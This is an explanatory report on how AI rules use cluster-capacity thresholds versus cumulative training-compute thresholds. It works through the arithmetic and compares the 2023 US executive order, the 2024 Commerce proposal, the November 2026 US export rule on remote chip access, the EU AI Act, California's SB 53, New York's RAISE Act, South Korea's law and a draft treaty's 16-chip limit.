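# Cluster capacity thresholds and cumulative training-compute thresholds in AI rules

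## What is the difference between a cluster's capacity and a model's total training compute?

Some AI laws use computing thresholds to decide whom they cover. A capacity trigger applies once a computing cluster, meaning a set of computers networked so that they can work on one task, can perform more than a certain number of operations per second. A total-compute trigger applies once training a model has used more than a certain number of operations in total, however long that took. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, contained both, while the European Union's AI Act uses a total-compute trigger.

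An operation is one elementary calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI training mostly uses floating-point operations (FLOP), named after the way the computer stores the numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^20 as an example of a threshold for cluster capacity and 10^25 as an example of a ceiling for a training run. The first figure is the number of operations a cluster can perform in a unit of time, while the second is the total for the whole run, so comparing them requires a length of time.

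The notation makes the confusion worse. Al Ramiah and colleagues write FLOP for the amount of computation and FLOPS for the speed, but many research papers write FLOPs, with a small s, for the amount. Writing the speed as FLOP/s avoids the problem.

### From speed to total

Cluster capacity is the theoretical maximum speed of all the chips together. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 large AI clusters and calculated each cluster's capacity by adding up the maximum speeds that manufacturers advertise for its chips. The leading cluster in their data in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and a capacity of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

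Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Colossus at full speed would perform slightly more than that in one second.

No training run keeps its chips at full speed, because they have to wait for data from memory and results from other chips. The share of the theoretical maximum that a run achieves, called utilisation, varies a good deal. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports average utilisation of about 21% in training the language model of that name, with peaks of 31%, and only about 8% in one stage with more complicated data handling. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, cites a case in which communication between chips lowered utilisation from 32.5% to 27.9%, and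 others where it fell below 10%. Software also matters. Pilz and colleagues note that AMD's MI300X chip has a higher theoretical speed than Nvidia's H100, yet analysts judged it less useful for large-scale training.

With capacity R in operations per second, utilisation u as a fraction and time t in seconds, the cumulative training compute C is:

C = R × u × t

A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, has a capacity R of about 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), it would perform about 3.4 × 10^24 operations. At EngGPT2's average utilisation of 21%, the same cluster would perform only about 1.8 × 10^24 operations in that time, even though its capacity is unchanged.

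Some researchers report compute in petaflop-days, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) does. One petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Like the kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time. The 100-day run at 40% comes to roughly 39,600 petaflop-days.

### Counting from the model instead

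The same total can be estimated without knowing anything about the hardware. The usual formula is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model. D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, for a total of about six.

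Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) uses these figures to calculate a training total of 1.7 × 10^24 operations. The cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about 50 days to perform that many operations at 40% utilisation.

The formula is an approximation, and it needs adjusting for some models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters to process each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. For example, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) started from Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Using the total for N would inflate the estimate of that model's training compute more than twentyfold.

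Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from its own attempts, also doesn't fit the standard formula of six operations per parameter for each token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter to generate each token, six to learn from it, and often another two to run a reference copy of the model, for a total of eight or ten.

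The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer estimate training compute from either hardware use or the model's architecture, and require the estimate to be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The first method relies on records of chip usage and the second on records of the model's design and dataset, so a large gap between the two results would suggest that one estimate leaves something out.

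### Why one chip has several speeds

R depends on how many bits the computer uses for each number. Pilz and colleagues compare this to stating a sum of money to the cent or rounding it to the nearest billion, where the longer version is more precise but takes up more memory. AI developers mostly used 32 bits per number until the 2010s, moved to 16 late in that decade, and seem to be moving to 8. Shorter numbers are quicker to process. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the speed, according to NVIDIA (2022).

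NVIDIA's advertised figures for the H100 also assume sparsity, a feature that doubles the nominal speed by skipping some calculations when many of the model's values are zero. The specifications list 1,979 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit. Pilz and colleagues exclude sparsity when they measure capacity, which halves the figures to 989.5 and 1,979 trillion.

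This matters quite a lot for a legal threshold. The table shows how many H100s a cluster needs to reach a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, excluding sparsity. It also gives each format's total processing performance (TPP), the measure that US export controls use. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers.

| Number format | Peak speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed for 10^20 operations per second | TPP of one H100 |
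|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | about 50,500 | 15,832 |
| 16-bit | 989.5 | about 101,000 | 15,832 |
| 64-bit | 67 | about 1.5 million | 4,288 |

A rule that sets a threshold of 10^20 operations per second without naming a number format leaves unclear whether it covers a cluster of 60,000 H100s. If the rule also doesn't exclude sparsity, about 25,000 chips would be enough to reach the threshold. Drafters can fix this by naming the number format and ruling out sparse figures in the definition, or by using a measure like TPP.

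TPP corrects for the number format because moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's speed but halves the bit length. A chip therefore has the same TPP across the formats common in AI training. The H100's TPP is much lower for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, because the chip is comparatively slow at it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US agency in charge of export controls, used a limit of 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory speed to decide which chips could get a case-by-case licence review for sale to China.

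TPP also adds up across chips. An earlier US framework gave countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates this to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip, which is in line with the table.

For one licence exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines "cumulative TPP" as the total TPP of all the eligible chips that a single buyer receives in a calendar year. Despite the word "cumulative", this is a sum of chip speeds. It measures how much hardware the buyer acquired, not how many operations that hardware later performed.

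Cumulative training compute, as usually calculated, does not depend on the bit length of the arithmetic. The formula is 6ND, which does not include bit length, so the same model trained on the same data has the same total in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit run finishes sooner if the chips reach the same utilisation.

### Why regulators use compute at all

Regulators care about what a model can do and what harm might follow, and they use the number of operations as a proxy for these. Heim and Koessler make the most detailed case for this proxy, based largely on two of its properties.

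The first is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and people rely on them more, so their failures matter more. A developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold will generally get a weaker model if the training methods stay the same.

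The second is timing. The developer chooses N and D before training begins, so anyone with the plan can estimate the total before the model exists. Companies already do this to set their budgets. A regulator can then require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Tests of dangerous capabilities might be a better guide to risk, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that these tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for.

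Heim and Koessler also note that compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps small developers out of scope. They estimate that chip time costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26, assuming a rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call rather optimistic.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. It correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The harm a capable model causes also depends on who uses it and how well society can defend itself. The researcher Sara Hooker has questioned on such grounds whether compute thresholds are a sound basis for regulation. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy, but argue that it is good enough as an initial filter to identify models that need a closer look,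 with safety measures chosen after further evaluation. That seems right for a duty to notify or test, but a ban would be much harder to defend on the same basis.

These arguments are about the total compute used to train a model, and they apply only partly to cluster capacity. A fast cluster makes a large training run possible within a reasonable time, but the owner may never attempt one. The same machines could be used entirely to run finished models for customers, and raw computing speed is a poor measure of how well they do that. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's H20, which matches the H100 on some of this work with about a seventh of its raw computing speed.

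### Equipment and history

A capacity trigger depends only on the equipment, so it contains R but not u or t. It applies from the day the owner connects enough chips, whether the chips are training a model, serving customers or standing idle. An inspector could in principle check whether a cluster meets it by counting the chips and looking up their specifications.

A total-compute trigger depends on how much computation was used to train a model. Qwen3-8B's total is 1.7 × 10^24 operations whether its developer used 1,000 H100s for 50 days or 10,000 for five, and it doesn't change if the developer later sells every chip. A regulator can't determine this total from the hardware alone. It needs to know either what the machines did and for how long, or how large the model is and how much data it was trained on.

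## Which rules use which trigger, and why?

By December 2026, most AI laws in force that had a compute threshold used a total-compute trigger. The European Union, California and South Korea each had one, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the US, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained both a total-compute trigger and a capacity trigger. So did a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to carry out the order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. Capacity triggers remain in US export controls, most recently in a rule on remote access to chips that took effect on 19 November 2026.

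| Rule | Threshold | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Report the cluster's existence, location and computing power | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal, clusters | More than 10^20 operations per second, excluding sparsity | Notify every quarter and answer questions | Never final |
| US remote-access export rule | More than 12,000,000 TPP provided to companies from China and other listed places | Obtain a licence | In force since 19 November 2026 |
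| Executive Order 14110, models | More than 10^26 operations in total (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal, models | More than 10^26 operations in total | Notify every quarter and answer questions | Never final |
| US export control on model weights | 10^26 operations in total | Obtain a licence to export the weights | Never enforced; removed 19 November 2026 |
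| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in total | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in total | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations in total | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
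| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations in total, with further conditions | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | In force since 22 January 2026 |

### The executive order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting two sets of information.

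The first came from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order used this term for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

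The second set of reports came from anyone who acquired, built or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, whether or not they trained models themselves. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

The order left the exact thresholds to the Commerce Department and set interim figures. For models, the figure was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. For clusters, it was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with conditions on location and networking.

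The two main figures are fairly consistent. A cluster at the capacity threshold, running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The capacity trigger therefore covered owners who could carry out a reportable training run in about a month.

The biological threshold had no matching capacity threshold. Its lower figure of 10^23 operations makes sense because specialised models are trained on a narrower subject and may need much less compute to become good at it. The cluster of 1,000 H100s from the earlier example would pass that figure in about three days at 40% utilisation, although it has only about a hundredth of the capacity that the order required owners to report. A capacity trigger low enough to cover such runs would also have covered a great many ordinary clusters.

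The order's interim threshold covered "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, yet companies were supposed to report training they had only planned. On a strict reading, a developer halfway through its first very large run did not yet have a model above the threshold. The Commerce Department's proposal the following year dealt with this problem.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

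The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies in January 2024. In September it published a plan to require regular reports in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. Companies, other organisations and individuals would have to notify the bureau if they carried out a training run above 10^26 operations, or if they acquired or built a cluster with capacity above 10^20 operations per second. They would also have to report plans to do either within six months, which would close the gap in the order. The bureau intended to cover biological models in a separate survey.

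Companies would have to file notices every quarter. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send the company questions, and the company would have to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this each quarter and could stop after seven confirmations in a row.

The proposal also made the capacity figure more precise. It excluded sparsity, which can double an H100's rated speed. It followed industry practice in counting multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations; counting them as one would halve the figure. But it did not name a number format, so an owner of 70,000 H100s, which exceed the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic but not in 16-bit, would have had reason to ask which format applied.

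The bureau cited national defence because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about American industry. The bureau expected makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software to build advanced models into their products. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models, whether the models were reliable and how well their developers protected them against cyberattack. It also had to prepare for foreign adversaries or terrorists using such models.

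In the same explanation, the bureau justified counting clusters by saying it wanted to know which companies had "the computing hardware necessary to develop" these models, as well as which planned to do so. Asking about hardware is sensible in an industrial survey, because an owner's plans can change much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

The questions did not match this purpose very well, though. The proposal required the bureau to ask about training activities, model weights, red-teaming results and other information on model safety. It did not require questions about a cluster's location or speed, although the order required owners to report both. The bureau was free to add these topics, but an owner who only rented out machines would have found little to answer on the required list.

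### Objections to the proposal

The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular how often companies should report, how to collect and store their answers, and where to set the thresholds. There are real objections on all three points, and another about the legal basis.

The bureau expected the burden of quarterly reporting to fall on very few companies. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. With 15 respondents, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a single training run.

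More seriously, the schedule could be too slow. Suppose a company decided on 20 April to begin a large run on 1 May. Its 15 April notice would not have covered the run, and the next would not be due until 15 July. A cluster at the capacity threshold could pass 10^26 operations by the end of May. The six-month forward window works well for companies that plan far ahead, and most do, because clusters of this size take a long time to build. But a company that already owned such a cluster could decide much faster. Requiring a notice within a fixed number of days after the decision to train would remove the delay.

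Storage is a harder problem, because the answers would have put the training plans and security arrangements of America's leading AI companies in one place, making an attractive target for spies. The bureau acknowledged that the information was extremely sensitive and pointed out that the Defense Production Act prohibits publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. This protects companies against disclosure by officials, but not against theft. The bureau could have reduced the risk by collecting less, for instance by inspecting detailed security records at the companies.

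The bureau observed that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule would have covered few or no existing models. The bureau wanted notice of the next generation of models before they existed, and a threshold just above current practice provides that. It also promised to update the figures as the technology changed, which could have meant raising them to keep the number of companies covered small.

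The legal basis was also open to challenge. The Defense Production Act lets the government gather information for studies of the industrial base, and counting large clusters looks very much like such a study. Regular questions about whether a model could copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon look more like safety regulation, which Congress had not passed. The bureau replied that the armed forces would depend on these models and might have to defend against them, so their safety was a defence matter. That argument has some force, but by the same reasoning the government could use the law to question almost any industry whose products the military buys. A separate statute would have given the reporting duty a firmer basis and made it harder for the next president to remove.

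No court had to decide the point. The proposal depended on an order that lasted less than fifteen months, and the instruction to collect the reports ended with it.

### The export rule of November 2026

US export controls had relied on hardware speed for some time. Rules from October 2022 restricted the supply of chips for supercomputers in China and defined a supercomputer partly by a capacity of at least 10^17 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 32-bit, within a limited physical space. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit figure. Unlike the executive order and the 2024 proposal, this definition specifies the number format.

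Those controls covered shipping chips but not renting them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips without a licence could therefore use the same chips in a data centre in a third country.

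Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order had changed the official term.

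The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12,000,000 TPP, at a single data centre or across linked ones. That is about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. In 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the capacity that the 2023 order required owners to report.

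The 2023 order's threshold, however, applied to the capacity of the whole cluster, whoever used it, while the 2026 threshold counts only the computing power a data centre provides to the listed companies. A data centre with 50,000 H100s would stay below the 2026 threshold if those companies used only 500 of the chips, but one with 1,000 H100s would exceed it by renting them all to a single Chinese company.

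The threshold is so much lower because it has a different purpose. The 2023 figure was meant to find the few largest clusters in the country. The bureau describes the new rule as a logical extension of an existing policy, under which the US government already required a licence to send advanced chips to companies from the listed places. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold can therefore be read as an allowance for modest use.

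A capacity trigger suits this purpose better than a cumulative training-compute trigger. The exporter must decide before shipping the chips whether it needs a licence, and at that point nobody has trained anything on them. The data centre's operator can count the chips it intends to rent out, but only its customers know how large their models will be. The bureau was concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, since a finished model can help with cyberattacks or weapons design. A cumulative training-compute trigger would miss a company that used thousands of chips only to run a model it had trained elsewhere.

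However, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shops and social media show their users, because the bureau did not consider them a comparable threat. TPP is the same whether the chips run such a system or train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to find out what its customer is doing, and an inspector who only counts chips can't tell whether the exemption applies.

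The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre with no such customers later begins to provide more than the threshold to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must then obtain a licence from the bureau. Data centres that already provided this much before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026 (until 17 February 2027) to obtain one or face restrictions on future exports. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

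Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be among the main subjects for companies to raise in their comments, which the bureau accepts until 19 January 2027. Much depends on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all the listed companies together. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would use about 7.9 million TPP individually and 15.8 million together. The bureau's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while the law firm's summary refers to "companies". If the bureau adds the customers together, an operator could need a licence because of a contract with one small customer. If it does not, a corporate group could spread its use over several subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Counting all the companies under one ultimate parent as a single customer would avoid both results.

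The rule sets no compute threshold for five countries. Exporters need a licence to send any quantity of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. A rule based on destination is easier to apply than a capacity threshold, since an exporter always knows the destination, but it burdens buyers with no connection to China.

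### The end of the control on model weights

The same rule removed a total-compute trigger from US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, had introduced a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models trained with 10^26 or more operations, the same figure as in the 2023 order. The framework also set the country TPP quotas described above, so it used hardware speed to limit chips and total training compute to limit models.

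Total training compute was the natural trigger for export controls on model weights. Weights are a file that someone can copy to another country in hours, so the controls need a measure that stays with the model. The speed of the cluster that produced the weights doesn't show how capable the model is.

The control would have been difficult for cloud companies to apply because they would have had to rely on what customers told them about their plans. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned that a cloud provider might in some cases be aiding a violation if a customer trained a model on its machines and then exported the weights. It advised providers to ask customers about their intentions and apply for a licence where necessary.

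Nobody had to comply with the framework. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until mid-May to comply, 120 days after its publication on 15 January. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the framework. The November 2026 rule formally deleted most of it, including the category for model weights.

### The laws that use totals

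The EU AI Act sets the lowest of the main cumulative training-compute thresholds. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the category of models with systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the authorities. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to the category.

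The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a second, lower figure. They treat 10^23 operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided it can also generate language, images or video. Such a model carries lighter duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. Because the duties grow with compute, any single threshold matters less.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, adopted the order's figure of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model when they release it, and normally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The revenue test exempts small companies from the heaviest duties, even if they obtain enough compute for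 a very large run.

New York's legislature originally wanted the RAISE Act's trigger to combine 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. Governor Hochul signed the law in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's. The amended version keeps the 10^26 figure but applies its main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million. Because the two states' definitions are similar, companies don't have to calculate two different compute totals for the same model.

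South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 operations and adds further conditions, including that the system could have a wide and serious effect on people's safety or basic rights. The government can change the decree without returning to parliament, which is useful because the figure may soon be outdated. Operators above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

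These laws use total training compute because their duties concern particular models. Only the developer can test the model, describe it to the public and report what goes wrong with it. If the developer rented a cluster, a capacity trigger would put these duties on the cluster's owner, which may be a cloud company that has never seen the model.

Choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 means deciding how many developers to include. Chip time for a run at the lower figure costs about a tenth as much, so the EU's law, which uses that figure, covers a much wider group. The law can be this broad because a provider can argue that its model belongs outside the category.

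### What each trigger reveals, when and to whom

An owner knows a cluster's capacity before any training starts, usually from the moment it orders the chips. The manufacturer also has a record of the sale, and a cloud provider knows how many chips each customer rents. A government can compare these records with what the owner reports. The 2024 proposal would have given the bureau up to six months' notice of a new cluster, enough time to ask what the owner intended to do with it.

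The government can learn little about a cluster's use from its capacity, and a cluster above the threshold may not be used for AI. A weather centre with 60,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second in the 64-bit arithmetic it uses for forecasts. The same machines could perform 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. They would have met the order's threshold because it was based on what the hardware could do for AI training.

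This over-inclusion matters mainly when the duty is strict. Under the 2024 proposal, the weather centre would have had to send some emails and answer a questionnaire. A licence requirement or a ban on clusters above a certain speed would burden the centre, and companies that only serve users, much more. A capacity trigger with a strict duty therefore needs exemptions by use, as the 2026 rule shows, and each exemption requires information that can't be obtained from the hardware.

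A cumulative compute threshold identifies the model and does not cover the weather centre, but only the developer knows the training total well. A cloud provider can calculate an upper limit by assuming that the customer's chips ran at full speed throughout. For example, 500 H100s rented for 100 days could perform at most about 8.5 × 10^24 operations, even in 8-bit arithmetic, so that contract alone could not produce a model above the EU threshold. For larger contracts, the provider can only say that the customer might have crossed the threshold, and it knows nothing about machines the customer rents from a competitor.

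California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of clusters with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Developers would still have been responsible for making their models safe. SB 53 dropped the requirement for cluster operators, so California's law now depends on developers to recognise that they have crossed the training-compute threshold.

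The total also becomes certain only late in the run. A developer can plan for 8 × 10^25 operations but continue past 10^26 because the model is still improving, or plan to exceed 10^26 but stop early because the results are poor. If a law applies only after the threshold is crossed, regulators may learn about the model too late to influence its training. A cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second and 40% utilisation would cross the EU's 10^25 threshold in about three days. If the developer gave notice two weeks after that, the run would already have used nearly six times the threshold.

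The AI Act avoids most of this delay. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate their computing resources in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. SB 53 similarly covers a developer who has started training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. Both laws can therefore impose duties before a run reaches the threshold, but they rely on the developer's plans, which outsiders have little means of checking during the run.

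## How does a small cluster running for a long time stay under a capacity trigger?

A capacity trigger has no clock. It treats a cluster the same whether the machines run for a week or for three years, so a developer with a slow cluster can stay under it and still reach a high total by running for long enough. Rearranging C = R × u × t gives the time needed:

t = C / (R × u)

A cluster half as fast takes twice as long to do the same amount of computation. The table gives the times for a range of clusters, all at 40% utilisation, with capacity measured in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity.

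| Cluster capacity (operations per second) | Number of H100s | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | about 101,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10^19 | about 50,500 | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 10^19 | about 10,100 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 8 × 10^18 | about 8,100 | 36 days | 362 days |
| 10^18 | about 1,010 | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 7.5 × 10^17 | about 758 | 386 days | 10.6 years |
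| 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 50 years | 500 years |

Under the 2023 executive order, the owner of a cluster with half the threshold capacity did not have to report the cluster, but could have completed a run of 10^26 operations on it in 58 days. At a tenth of the threshold, the run would have taken 289 days. It would have taken more than a year only at capacities below about 8 × 10^18 operations per second, less than a twelfth of the threshold.

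In 2019, the leading cluster would have needed more than two years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. That cluster, a US government computer called Summit, had less than a fiftieth of the speed of Colossus, according to Pilz and colleagues. Leading clusters have since grown about 2.5-fold a year. *Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 15 times the order's threshold, so a cluster at half the threshold is no longer exceptional.

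The gap had limited effect in the order itself, because the total-compute trigger applied at any cluster speed. A developer who trained at half the threshold speed would still have had to report a run that exceeded the total-compute threshold. But the government would have lost its second source of information, a cluster report that could have prompted it to ask about the run.

### The export rule and the 16-chip limit

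The US export rule of November 2026 has no total-compute trigger. Its threshold is 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s, and as Morrison Foerster describe it, the threshold does not specify a time period. A customer using just under that capacity in 16-bit arithmetic would reach 10^25 operations in about 386 days and 10^26 in more than ten years. In 8-bit arithmetic, the times halve to about 193 days and 5.3 years.

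The rule therefore keeps a customer who stays under the threshold from doing the largest training runs, but not smaller ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 operations. The same customer could perform that many operations in under four months using 16-bit arithmetic.

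Because the sources of the threshold's limit are chip numbers and not running time, the rule is also stricter on short jobs than on long ones. A data centre that provides 3,000 H100s to a Chinese company for 30 days exceeds the threshold, although the chips perform only about 3 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. A data centre that provides 750 H100s for three years stays below it, although those chips perform about nine times as many operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security could correct this by adding a limit on the chip-hours one customer may use in a year. Cloud companies commonly charge by the chip-hour, so many operators already have the figures.

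Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set a much lower capacity limit in their draft treaty. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The capacity limit is meant to make a prohibited run on unmonitored chips too slow to be worthwhile.

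At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Switching to 8-bit would not lower the count, since the draft counts operations in whichever way gives the higher total. A patient developer might accept a two-year run.

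The limit could hardly be much lower. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few private individuals own that many, and inspectors would struggle to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They accept that the limit might have to fall to eight, which would double all the times.

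The draft's rule for existing models is weaker. Once the treaty is in force, nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to further train a model that existed before it. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s reach that total in about 73 days, and eight reach it in less than five months. Extending the time to two years would require a limit of fewer than two H100s, which would cover many ordinary workstations. The capacity limit can't enforce this rule, so the draft has to depend on its other measures, such as monitoring chip sales and protecting whistleblowers. Requiring owners of small clusters to keep records of long training jobs would also help.

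### Why developers don't simply train for longer

Companies spend billions of dollars on large clusters, rather than running small ones for longer, mainly because a slow run is overtaken by runs that start later. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) worked out how long a run can usefully be in *The longest training run*.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants to perform as many operations as possible before a deadline. Buying chips early leaves more time to use them, while buying late gets better chips for the same money. If chip performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g_H, chips bought a time T before the deadline will perform a total proportional to T × e^(−g_H × T). This is greatest when T = 1/g_H. Better training methods and rising budgets are further reasons to wait, so their rates are added:

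T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_S is the rate at which software improvements reduce the compute needed for a given result, and g_I is the rate at which spending grows. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so something that triples every year has a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

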